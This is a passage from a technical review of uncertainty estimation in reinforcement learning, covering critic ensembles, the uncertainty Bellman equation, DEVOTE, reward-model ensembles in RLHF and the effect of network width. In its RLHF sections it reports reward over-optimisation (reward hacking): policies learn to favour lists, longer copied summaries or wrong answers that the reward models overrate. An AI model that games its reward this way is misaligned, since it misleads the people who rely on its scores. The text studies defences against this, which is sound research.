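| 5 | 92.9 | 410 |
| 10 | 112.8 | 373 |
| 15 | 23 | −5 × 10⁶ |
| 20 | 0.4 | −2 × 10¹² |

For independent normal estimates, going from 10 to 15 critics moves the expected minimum only from 1.54 to 1.74 standard deviations below the mean, which is too small a change to turn a value of 373 into minus five million by itself. More likely, the shared minimum lowers the targets, the critics learn the lower values, and the next minimum is lower again. A user without access to the real environment would have trouble finding a safe number of critics, although values this extreme would be an obvious warning.

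The rank-one critic shares weights in the same way as a Batch Ensemble. The two studies differ in the rest of the design and in the tasks they cover.

| | Batch Ensemble in MSG | Rank-one critic |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Independent | Shared minimum |
| Pessimistic estimate | Mean minus 4 or 8 standard deviations | Lowest estimate |
| Number of critics | 4 or 64 | 2 to 20, tuned |
| Additional term | Optional: lowers the values of the policy's actions | Makes the policy favour recorded actions |
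| Running robots | Competitive | Average of 83.6 |
| AntMaze | Failed for most settings | Not tested |

The results do not conflict. Both studies found that critics with shared weights can do well on the running robots, but only Ghasemipour and colleagues tested them on AntMaze. The rank-one critic may well fail on AntMaze, because it combines shared weights with a shared minimum, and each did badly there when tested separately.

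## Carrying uncertainty through the Bellman equation

When each critic trains on its own targets, its errors at later steps carry into its estimates for earlier ones, so the critics' disagreement reflects uncertainty about the whole path ahead. An agent can also compute this uncertainty explicitly by estimating it at each step and passing it back with a second Bellman update.

### From one step to the whole return

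Uncertainty about a transition makes the value of an action uncertain only if the possible next states differ in value. Suppose the unmapped door always leads to the same one of two rooms, but the robot doesn't know which. If both rooms are worth 10, opening the door is worth 10 either way, ignoring the discount. If one is worth 20 and the other 0, and the robot considers them equally likely, the value of opening the door has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10.

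The value can also be uncertain when the next step is certain. A corridor that a robot has driven thousands of times may end at an unmapped staircase. The model has no uncertainty about any step in the corridor, but the value of entering the corridor is uncertain because that value depends on what happens at the staircase.

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, gave a rule for passing uncertainty back. Their agent has a Bayesian posterior over rewards and transition probabilities, and each plausible environment gives its policy a different value. The uncertainty u is meant to capture the variance of these values. With a discount factor, the rule is

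u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² × expected u(s′, a′)

where ν is the local variance, which comes from the current step alone, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The discount is squared because multiplying an uncertain quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ².

In a three-step chain with γ = 0.9 and a local variance of 1 at each step, the last step has u = 1. The middle step has u = 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.81, and the first has u = 1 + 0.81 × 1.81, or about 2.47. The standard deviation of the value at the start is about 1.57.

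### Adding variances instead of standard deviations

Many exploration methods add a bonus to the reward at each step, usually proportional to a standard deviation. Over the three-step chain, these bonuses add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, well above 1.57. The penalties that MOPO subtracts at each step add up in the same way.

O'Donoghue and colleagues illustrate the problem with summing bonuses using a choice between two actions. One earns a single random reward, and the other starts a chain of H steps with smaller random rewards whose total varies just as much. An agent that has tried both actions equally often is equally uncertain about their values. But the summed bonus for the chain is √H times too large, so the agent has to try the chain H times as often before the two bonuses match. In a simulation with H = 10, where the bonus is about 3.2 times too large, an agent that used the uncertainty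 Bellman equation quickly found that the single reward was better, while an agent with summed bonuses took much longer.

### When the result is an upper bound

O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that u is at least as large as the true posterior variance under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states, actions and steps, and the policy is fixed.
- The agent never visits the same state twice in an episode. A designer can always arrange this by treating each state at each time step as a separate state.
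- The average rewards lie in a known range, which limits the size of any value to some Q_max.
- What the agent believes about one step is independent of what it believes about later steps. The proof relies on this, and later work lists it as a separate assumption.

The theorem has no discount factor, and the researchers add γ² only when they turn to deep networks.

The bound can be very loose, because the local variance assumes the worst about later values. It is

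ν = variance of the average reward + Q_max² × sum over next states of (variance of the transition probability / its mean)

For the unmapped door, the probability of reaching each room is either 0 or 1, with mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. The sum is 0.25/0.5 + 0.25/0.5 = 1, so with values of up to 10, ν is at least 100. It is 100 even when both rooms are worth exactly 10 and the true variance is zero. A 2020 version by Zhou and colleagues replaces this term with the variance of the average value of the next state, which is zero when both rooms are worth the same.

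With neural networks, the result may also be too low, because errors at different steps are not independent. One badly fitted weight can distort the predictions at every step in the same direction. If the errors at the three steps of the chain were always identical, their standard deviations would add up to 2.71. The true variance would then be about 7.3, three times what the equation gives. An agent that used the equation's variance as a penalty would be too optimistic in the case where errors accumulate fastest.

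### The equation in Atari games

O'Donoghue and colleagues call their deep version a heuristic because the games revisit states, the policy keeps changing, and the agent can compute neither the local variance nor the solution exactly. They added a second output to DQN, a standard Q-learning agent for video games, and trained it to predict u. For the local variance, they treated the network's last layer as a linear regression, whose variance shrinks as the agent visits similar states. For each action, the agent multiplies √u by a fresh random number and adds the result to the action's value. It then takes the action with the highest total.

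The table gives results for 57 games. The agent with a reward bonus used the square root of the same local variance, and the 150-step agent passed uncertainty back over 150 steps at a time.

| Agent | Median score, % of human level | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79 | 21 |
| DQN with a reward bonus | 77 | 24 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, one-step | 95 | 26 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, 150-step | 126 | 35 |

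This supports adding variances rather than standard deviations, but the comparison is not exact because the bonus agent also took some purely random actions. The scores do not show whether u was the right size.

A network that learns u must also extrapolate it to actions missing from its experience. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors* (2026) points out that when an agent learns a value bonus by propagating local uncertainties, the bonus for an action rises only after the agent has tried it. An offline agent never tries unfamiliar actions, so they could keep a small penalty. PBRL addresses a similar problem by training on sampled actions, as do methods that use rollouts in a dynamics model.

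### Recovering the exact variance

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, found a local term that turns the upper bound into an equality. They assume that beliefs about different states' transitions are independent and that the agent never revisits a state. For a given state and policy, the local term is

variance of the average next value under the average model − average, over plausible models, of the variance of the next value within each model

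The "average next value" here is each next state's value averaged over the plausible models. The subtracted part is the spread due to chance alone.

Suppose a sorting gate sends the robot to one of two loading bays at random, and the robot knows the chances are equal. The value of each bay has a mean of 10 and a variance of 100, and the two values are independent. The value of entering the gate is the average of the two, so its variance, again ignoring the discount, is 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 100 = 50. This is lower than the variance for either bay because independent errors in the two values partly cancel.

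Zhou and colleagues' bound does not include this cancellation. The robot knows the gate's probabilities, so the bound's local term is zero and the bound equals the average variance of the bays, 100. In the exact equation, the first part of the local term is zero because both bays have the same average value. The subtracted part is a quarter of the average squared difference between the bays' values, or 200/4 = 50. The local term is therefore −50, and the total is −50 + 100 = 50.

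In general, the earlier bound is too high at each step by

g = average over plausible models of (variance of the next value − variance of the average next value)

which is 50 − 0 = 50 at the gate. This excess vanishes if both the environment and the policy are deterministic, or if the agent already knows the values of the next states. In a small example from the paper, the true variance is 15.7 and the earlier bound gives 21.3, which is 36% too high.

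Neural networks break the independence assumption here too. The sum can then be negative, which is impossible for a variance. Luis and colleagues usually replace negative local terms with zero. Under the theory's assumptions, this gives a value between the exact variance and the earlier bound.

### Experiments with exploration and offline learning

Luis and colleagues tested three estimates of the variance. In each case, they added the square root of the estimate to the average value so that the agent would explore. The first estimate came from their equation, the second came from the earlier bound, and the third was the variance of an ensemble of critics. In the deep version, they trained each critic on rollouts from a single dynamics model and trained another network to learn the solution to the equation.

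The first experiments used two grid worlds small enough to store every value in a table. In DeepSea, only an agent that moves right at every step finds the reward, and each move right incurs a small penalty. In the other, the agent explores seven connected rooms and sometimes lands in a random neighbouring cell. The paper's estimate led to the smallest losses during learning in both. It differed from the earlier bound even in DeepSea, which is deterministic, because the agent's prior allowed for random transitions. The bound's excess remains until the agent has learned that there are none.

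The gains were smaller with neural networks. On a pendulum task that gives a reward only near the upright position, the new estimate beat the earlier bound at all three noise levels, but an agent that averaged its critics, with no bonus, also did well. On three simulated walking and running tasks, the researchers found some improvement but say they cannot make broad claims. The variance of the critics tended to be larger than the other estimates, which made the agent explore too much.

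Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) apply the variance to offline learning in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*. They introduce QU-SAC, whose agent seeks or avoids uncertainty depending on one setting. They report that the variance gives better performance than other uncertainty estimates, both in exploration and on D4RL, and believe that QU-SAC is the first offline method based on an uncertainty Bellman equation.

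This is encouraging for penalties, but it does not test the exact equation, because Luis and colleagues found problems applying their theory directly to neural networks and used an approximation instead. A good D4RL score also does not show that the variance was accurate, as Sims and colleagues showed in their test with the true dynamics.

### Uncertainty that collapses between clusters of data

In September 2026, Diaz-Bone and colleagues identified three failures that occur when deep networks estimate and propagate the uncertainty of values, and built a method, DEVOTE, to correct them. Their experiments add uncertainty to the value for exploration and do not test penalties, but some of the failures would affect a penalty too.

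One of these is the loss of uncertainty in gaps between clusters of data, where an offline agent would then receive almost no penalty. They reduced this loss by using cosine waves as the fixed part of the network (a Fourier prior). To test whether the improvement extends beyond a made-up curve, they took eight standard regression datasets, sorted each along one input, held out the middle third and trained on most of the rest.

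The next table gives the area under the ROC curve for distinguishing familiar inputs from held-out inputs with large errors, and the linear correlation between uncertainty and error. The length scale sets how slowly the waves vary.

| Estimator | Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Correlation with error, eight datasets | Correlation with error, made-up curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 | 0.410 |
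| Random network prior | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.393 |
| Fourier prior, length scale 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 | 0.596 |
| Fourier prior, length scale 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 | 0.681 |

The Fourier prior was clearly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but on the real datasets the plain ensemble's uncertainty followed the errors more closely, and a penalty depends on that match. The training procedure probably explains much of this. For both kinds of prior, the uncertainty came from a network trained only to cancel the fixed part at the training inputs, without using the answers. The network could therefore learn where there were data, but not where the answers were hard to predict.

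### How the prior leaks into the reward

Another failure appears when a network with a fixed prior learns values instead of fixed answers. Each member's estimate is f + g, where f is the trainable part and g the fixed random part. The temporal-difference loss, which is the squared error of a Bellman update, compares this estimate with its target:

error = r + γ[f(s′, a′) + g(s′, a′)] − [f(s, a) + g(s, a)]

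Moving both g terms next to the reward gives

error = [r + γg(s′, a′) − g(s, a)] + γf(s′, a′) − f(s, a)

This is an ordinary Bellman error for f, except that the prior g changes the reward from r to r + γg(s′, a′) − g(s, a).

For example, suppose driving forward has a reward of −1 and γ = 0.9. If one member's prior is 3 for driving forward and −4 for the next action, its trainable part learns from a reward of −1 − 3.6 − 3 = −7.6. If another member's prior is −2 for driving forward and 5 for the next action, its trainable part learns from a reward of −1 + 4.5 + 2 = 5.5.

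The extra terms would not harm a perfect learner, because along a path they cancel one another until only −g(s, a) remains, which is exactly what f needs to cancel the prior. But a real network fits each target imperfectly, and the Bellman update copies its errors into earlier estimates. A prior that varies quickly helps keep uncertainty from collapsing, but it also makes the extra terms larger and so can make the leak worse. On the simulated running robot, training with the usual loss clearly overestimated the value of the starting state when the prior's length scale was short.

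### Training the parts separately

DEVOTE splits the trainable part in three, so that each member's estimate is b + c + ρ + g:

- The base network b learns the ordinary value, with target r + γb(s′, a′). All the members share it.
- The corrector c learns to output −g(s, a), so that c + g is near zero where there are data.
- The residual network ρ learns how much of the prior remains uncancelled later on, with target γ(c + g + ρ)(s′, a′).

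The separated loss is the sum of the three squared errors. The usual loss also includes products of these errors, which allow an error in one part to offset an error in another. Diaz-Bone and colleagues drop the products and show that, if the networks are flexible enough and the targets are held fixed, the solution that minimises the separated loss also minimises the usual one.

Suppose the robot's policy drives forward into the dock and then reverses, an action that never appears in the data. The corrector cancels the prior for driving forward, leaving 0, but it can only extrapolate for reversing, leaving −5 in one member and 4 in another. The residual networks pass −4.5 and 3.6 back to driving forward, while the base network still learns from the true reward of −1.

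Each member sums its own remainders, so errors that its prior shares across steps add up in full, while unrelated errors partly cancel. Unlike the uncertainty Bellman equation, this method does not assume independence. But c, ρ and g do not depend on the reward, so two unfamiliar places can look equally uncertain even if the return hardly varies in one and depends heavily on a staircase in the other.

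To test the separated loss on the cartpole swing-up task, Diaz-Bone and colleagues froze a partly trained policy and trained only the critics. They compared the predicted values with returns from running the policy in the simulator. With the usual loss, uncertainty was almost as high in frequently visited states as in rare ones. With the separated loss, it fell in the frequent states and stayed high in the rare ones.

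The separated loss was better at detecting unfamiliar states, and its uncertainty correlated more strongly with the error in the value, across the length scales tested, except on the running robot, where both measures improved only at length scales of 2.5 or more. The paper plots these gains, averaged over three runs, without stating their size. Value estimates in rare states were still often wrong, sometimes by more than one predicted standard deviation.

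This is the DEVOTE experiment most relevant to penalties, because a penalty needs both properties. It still tests an easier problem than offline learning, because the critics evaluated the same policy that collected their data.

### Networks that stop adapting

The remaining failure occurs because the target keeps changing. As an exploring agent visits new states, the corrector cancels the prior there, and other states become the most uncertain. The residual network and the exploring policy then have to keep relearning, and deep networks can gradually lose the ability to learn.

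Diaz-Bone and colleagues demonstrated this in a U-shaped maze with no reward. Without intervention, a growing share of the policy network's units became almost inactive, and the agent stopped exploring before it had visited the whole maze. The remedy is a soft reset, which periodically mixes the weights with new random ones. At a strength of 0.5, a weight of 2.0 mixed with a random value of −0.4 becomes 0.8. Stronger resets led the agent to visit more of the maze. Inactive units only partly explain the problem, since the agent still explored too little with a moderate reset that nearly eliminated them.

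This should be less of a problem in offline learning because the dataset never grows, although the residual network's target still moves as the policy changes during training. Nobody has tested whether soft resets help a pessimistic agent.

### From an exploration bonus to a penalty

The full version of DEVOTE visited at least as many states as every competing method in three environments without rewards, and earned the highest returns on two robot tasks with rewards. Removing any one part reduced how many states it visited in the two continuous environments without rewards.

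The full method also differs from the separated loss by passing back the absolute size of each remainder, so positive and negative remainders no longer cancel. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found this more stable and more effective for exploration. But it adds up uncertainty much like the summed bonuses that O'Donoghue and colleagues criticised. Overestimating uncertainty wastes some of an explorer's time, while it could make an offline agent that penalises uncertainty reject a good plan merely because it is long.

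The length scale is another obstacle, because in offline learning the designer would have to choose it from the dataset alone. In the reward-free tests, Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose it for each environment by measuring how well the agent explored. The best value was 1 for a maze and 7.5 for the running robot.

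## Penalising uncertain reward models in language-model training

A language model needs no dynamics model, because the state after each word is the text so far with that word added. The uncertain part is the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Under the usual formula, a lead of 1 point corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 2 points to 88%. The language model, which is the policy, is then trained to write answers with high scores, often with the PPO algorithm. As training continues, it can find answers that the reward model overrates, so the score keeps rising while the true quality falls. This is called reward over-optimisation, and it is the counterpart of model exploitation.

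### Combining several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, train several reward models and compare three ways to combine their scores. The policy can maximise the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus λ times the variance. Suppose three reward models score two answers as follows.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
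| The three scores | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Average | 5 | 6 |
| Lowest | 4 | 3 |
| Variance | 0.67 | 6 |
| Average minus 0.1 × variance | 4.93 | 5.4 |
| Average minus 0.5 × variance | 4.67 | 3 |

B has the higher average score, but A has the higher worst-case score. With the variance penalty, B ranks higher at λ = 0.1 and A ranks higher at λ = 0.5, with the ranking switching at about 0.19. The ranking also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the averages but quadruples the variances, so A then ranks higher even at λ = 0.1.

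Scores from different reward models may not be comparable. Training on comparisons fixes only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding any constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt would leave its fit to the data unchanged. If the third model's scores were 10 points lower, they would be −4 for A and −1 for B, and the worst case would favour B. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

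### Tests with a simulated human judge

Measuring over-optimisation requires a measure of true quality, and human ratings are expensive. Coste and colleagues instead used a method introduced by Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human raters. It labels the comparisons used to train the smaller reward models and later scores the policy's answers. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the smaller reward models between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Because human annotators often disagree, Coste and colleagues also ran tests with 25% of the labels flipped.

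Each ensemble had five reward models, which started from the same pretrained model and used the same training data but different random seeds. The researchers used the ensembles for best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates up to 12,500 answers to a prompt and the one with the highest score is returned, without further training. They also used the ensembles to train the policy with PPO for 3,000 steps.

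In best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model by up to about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to over-optimisation, but taking the lowest reward or penalising variance did not. Under PPO, these last two methods reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

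The next table shows how often the gold model rated an ensemble's answer above a single reward model's, with noisy labels and λ = 0.5.

| Size of reward models | Best-of-n, average | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, average | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, most of the gain came from averaging, and the penalty added little. It added more under PPO, probably because PPO can lead the policy to write answers it would almost never have written before. The PPO figures have standard deviations of 3 to 4 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

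These results test the finished policy, not the uncertainty estimate. Coste and colleagues also measured how the ensemble's variance changed during PPO. With noisy labels, it rose about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the ensemble's average score, but only about 20% with a variance penalty at λ = 0.1. The penalty therefore kept the policy to answers on which the reward models agreed. They did not compare the variance with the error in each answer's score.

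A policy that avoided over-optimisation could still give false answers. When asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, a policy trained with a single reward model repeatedly described the airport as a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty was less repetitive but wrongly placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city.

### Why the pretraining seed matters

The reward models in that study's ensembles all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether this limits how much the reward models differ. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. A "pretrain" ensemble combines five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and a "finetune" ensemble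 combines five that share a pretrained model.

Two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and being a helpful assistant, used comparisons made by people. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. This disagreement grew as the policy trained against one of them.

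In best-of-n sampling with the largest reward models, the selected summaries beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 90% with a pretrain ensemble. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average helped slightly with smaller reward models on this task, but the plain average was usually best or nearly best, and using the lowest score generally did worse. The choice of ensemble members therefore seems to matter at least as much as the penalty.

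These figures come from a larger reward model, which was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller models and might share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also asked PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model, to pick the better answer. Its choices also favoured the ensembles, but they showed more over-optimisation under PPO than the larger reward model's scores had. PaLM 2 was not trained on the comparisons, so it is a more independent judge, but its choices are still a proxy for human preferences.

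### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the trained policies' answers by hand and found patterns that even pretrain ensembles rewarded. On the assistant task, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the human comparison data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores for these changes, so disagreement between the models did not reveal them.

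Suppose five reward models each have an error variance of 1 on some kind of answer, and half of that variance comes from an error they all share. Averaging their scores reduces the error variance to 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, and adding more such models cannot reduce it below 0.5. A penalty based on how much the models disagree accounts only for the half of the variance that comes from errors they do not share.

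In 2022, Gleave and Irving used ensemble disagreement to choose which new comparisons people should label. This worked no better than choosing at random, according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026). Shared errors may also explain this result. Eisenstein and colleagues note that Gleave and Irving attributed it to the pretrained model their ensemble members shared.

Pretraining several reward models takes a lot of compute, so other researchers have looked for ensembles that need less. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), PPO reached about the same gold score with a single three-headed reward model as with three full reward models. The gold scores again came from a larger reward model. The three-headed model uses less compute, but its heads cannot have the variety that separate pretraining provides.

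Even different model families may not provide enough variety. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a test on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems with known answers. The reward was the average approval of four language models from different families, including the model being trained. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. Correct answers are a better test than a gold model's scores. But because the reward was a plain average, the test does not show whether penalising disagreement would have prevented the fall.

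### Newer estimates of reward uncertainty

*RewardUQ* (2026) tests the uncertainty estimates without training a policy. It compares Monte Carlo dropout, a Bayesian output layer and two kinds of ensemble. Each method gives every answer a score and a range. A prediction about which of two answers is better counts as confident if their ranges do not overlap. For example, scores of 2 ± 0.6 and 1 ± 0.3 give a confident prediction, because the first range starts at 1.4 and the second ends at 1.3. A good method makes many confident predictions that are right and few that are wrong.

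The Bayesian output layer ranked highest in most settings, but an ensemble of small networks beat it when both were trained on one of the three datasets. The language model's size and earlier training mattered most. Methods that keep the language model fixed did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model. The tests used labelled pairs from a standard benchmark, so they do not show how reliable the estimates are on answers from a policy trained to exploit the reward model.

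Other methods have a single reward model output a distribution of scores. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) compares the distribution for each new answer with those for recent answers, and subtracts λ times the resulting uncertainty from the reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) predicts several percentiles of the reward and uses conformal prediction to set the width of the range. As with dynamics models, the conformal guarantee applies to answers like those in the calibration data, and the policy's answers become less like these as it trains. A wide range may also reflect disagreement between people, which is not epistemic uncertainty.

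### Uncertainty-aware reward discounting

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides by the uncertainty instead of subtracting it:

score = average value / (1 + λ × (ασ_m + βσ_h))

where σ_m is the disagreement among five value functions and σ_h is the disagreement among three annotators. Singha sets λ to 2 and both weights, α and β, to 0.5. An action with an average value of 10 and disagreements of 3 and 1 then scores 10 / (1 + 4) = 2. The formula works as intended only for positive values. An action worth −10 with the same disagreements would score −2, so uncertainty would make a bad action look better.

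The method is meant for learning from human feedback, but the experiments involve no language model and no people. The main experiments use grid worlds in which some squares are traps that give a high reward but harm the true objective. On the largest grid, the method cut visits to traps by 93.6% compared with an ordinary Q-learning agent. When the method's components were tested separately, trap visits were 16.2 for the ordinary agent, 4 with the value functions' disagreement alone, 9 with the annotators' disagreement alone and about 0 with both.

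The annotators are simulated, and Singha makes one of them five times as noisy on trap squares as elsewhere, so the uncertainty signal is high at the traps by design. Real annotators might all like the same misleading answer. Singha also reports a headline alignment gap of 3.2, defined as the difference between observed and true returns, but the returns in the same table are 9.1 and −4.0, which differ by 13.1. The experiments show that discounting can work when uncertainty is high in the right places, but they are not evidence that it works in language-model training.

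### Comparison with the KL penalty

The usual protection against over-optimisation is a penalty on drifting from the starting model. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations still used it in 2026. The reward for an answer becomes

reward − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

where β is now the weight of this penalty. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. If the policy has made an answer 20 times as likely, the logarithm is 3.0, and the penalty is 0.03 at β = 0.01 or 0.6 at β = 0.2.

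The KL penalty does not depend on the reward models, so it can limit the effect of an error they all share if exploiting that error takes the policy far from its starting point. But it also penalises real improvements. Disagreement between the reward models can flag a doubtful score on an answer that the starting model often gives, and penalising disagreement leaves the policy free to change where the reward models agree. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the KL penalty limits the damage from a bad reward without repairing the reward. It also notes that some recent large-scale training, for example with rule-based rewards, works without a KL penalty.

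The habit of writing lists could escape both the KL penalty and the penalty on ensemble disagreement. If a starting model writes lists 8% of the time, raising this to 50% while changing nothing else gives a KL divergence of 0.61. At β = 0.01, the KL penalty would average 0.006 per answer. The reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensemble did not disagree about lists.

Coste and colleagues did the most to separate the effects of the KL penalty from those of penalising ensemble disagreement. Under PPO with noisy labels, a single reward model needed a KL weight of β = 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, which substantially lowered the final gold score. Using the ensemble's worst case or penalising its variance required only β = 0.01, with no notable loss in gold score. Without any KL penalty, these two methods reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. For the main comparison, Coste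 and colleagues chose β for each method by its final gold score, which is not available in real training. Eisenstein and colleagues also varied the KL weight, and found that pretrain ensembles gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than single reward models. This supports using both penalties, though the gain in Eisenstein and colleagues' study came mainly from using an ensemble rather than from penalising its disagreement.

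Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose setting one weight from the other. They imagine an adversary that lowers the expected reward but pays for departing from the ensemble's distribution of scores. The resulting pessimistic reward is

−β × log(average of e^(−score/β))

As β grows, this approaches the average score, and as β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the average minus 1/(2β) times the variance, so λ should be 1/(2β).

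With β = 0.01, this rule sets λ to 50, while Coste and colleagues used values such as 0.1 and 0.5. Answer B in the first example would then get 6 − 50 × 6 = −294, although no reward model scored it below 3. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation is too pessimistic when β is small, and that the adversary's β need not equal the KL weight. Their paper is purely theoretical, and the rule remains untested as a replacement for tuning λ.

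## How network architecture changes the estimate

Two ensembles trained on the same data can give different uncertainty estimates because one uses wider networks, even though neither has more information about the world. A penalty weight λ that suits one ensemble can therefore be too small for the other.

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that larger networks can give lower estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Bayesian theory usually predicts the opposite, because a larger model can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten image classifiers, and single classifiers with Monte Carlo dropout, varying the width of the networks and the number of training images. On MNIST (handwritten digits), both estimates fell as the networks got wider. On CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), both were low for large networks trained on few images,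 where the theory predicts the highest uncertainty.

The researchers then used the estimate to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers, which the networks had never seen. Large networks trained on few photographs did worse than random guessing, so a penalty based on the estimate would have been higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Small networks trained on many photographs also did worse than guessing, so network size alone does not explain the failure.

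### Wide networks as averages of smaller ones

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a wide network may behave like an average of many smaller ones. If M independent predictions each have a variance of 9, their average has a variance of 9/M, or 1 when M = 9. The members of an ensemble of such averages therefore disagree much less than the original predictors do.

Averaging networks in groups hides the disagreement within each group. Suppose four networks predict 8, 12, 10 and 14, which have a variance of 5. If the designer averages the first two and the last two, the results are 10 and 12, which have a variance of only 1. The remaining 4 is the variance within each pair, which can't be recovered from the averages.

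Kirsch first tested this with explicit averages. In a regression task with four training points on a noisy sine curve, he compared ten groups of small networks and increased the size of each group from 1 to 64. As the groups grew, the disagreement between their averages shrank, even far from the data. The same thing happened with groups of decision trees, so the effect is not specific to neural networks.

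He also divided 24 CIFAR-10 classifiers into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. Larger groups disagreed less with each other about images of house numbers, and their disagreement was a slightly less reliable way to detect these images. Part of this decline may come from having fewer groups to compare, since two averages give a rougher estimate of the spread than 24 do.

Kirsch repeated the MNIST experiment with ensembles of ten to test single wide networks. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the widest had 128 times as many in each layer. The last column gives the area under the ROC curve for telling digits from pictures of clothing.

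| Width | Epistemic uncertainty, digits | Accuracy, digits | Epistemic uncertainty, clothing | Detecting clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0397 | 98.0% | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| 4 | 0.0233 | 98.6% | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| 32 | 0.0110 | 98.7% | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| 128 | 0.0096 | 98.5% | 0.110 | 0.848 |

The estimate fell by about three quarters for digits and by about half for clothing. But detection improved slightly, because the ratio of the clothing estimate to the digit estimate rose from about six to more than 11. Ending rollouts when disagreement exceeds the largest value in the data might therefore work just as well with wider networks. But a designer who subtracts λ times the disagreement would have to roughly double λ to keep the same penalty on unfamiliar inputs.

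These numbers also show that the averaging explanation is at best partly right. If a network 128 times as wide were an average of 128 independent networks, the disagreement should have fallen to roughly 1/128 of its original size. It fell only to about a quarter, and almost all of that drop occurred by a width of 32.

Kirsch searched a single wide MNIST network for the smaller networks inside it and found ten by switching off different sets of weights. These sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the full width. This is consistent with the explanation, but the search favoured sub-networks that used different weights, so it may have created some of the disagreement.

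For large image classifiers, Kirsch used a simpler method. These networks normally average their features over the whole image before choosing a class. Kirsch removed this step to get a separate prediction from each part of the image, then used a covariance to measure how strongly accuracy fell as disagreement between the predictions rose. For ResNet-152, the covariance was 0.054 with 49 predictions, compared with 0.046 for the original network's own uncertainty. The method gave a lower covariance than the original network's uncertainty for ResNeXt-101 (0.043, compared with 0.046) and for MaxViT, which is partly a transformer (0.037 with 256 predictions, compared with 0.043). Different parts of a photograph also show different things, which could make the predictions differ without any hidden ensemble.

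Kirsch acknowledges that none of this proves that implicit averaging causes the fall in uncertainty. He also points to a theory that, under some conditions, infinitely wide networks learn the same function from every random start. The conditions matter, because the very wide critics in Ghasemipour and colleagues' analysis kept some of their random differences at actions missing from the data.

### When less disagreement is correct

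Lower disagreement is not necessarily a fault. If wider networks make smaller errors, their uncertainty should be lower too.

Suppose the predictions of small networks at some input are correct on average and have a variance of 9, so each network's expected squared error is also 9. If a wide network acts as an average of nine independent small ones, its variance and expected squared error both fall to 1, so the disagreement between wide networks still matches their expected squared error.

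Now suppose the small networks also share an error of 2. The expected squared error is 4 + 9 = 13 for a small network and 4 + 1 = 5 for a wide one. The wide network is more accurate, but disagreement accounts for only a fifth of its expected squared error, compared with about two thirds for the small network. An agent that used disagreement as its measure of uncertainty would therefore be too confident in the wide network.

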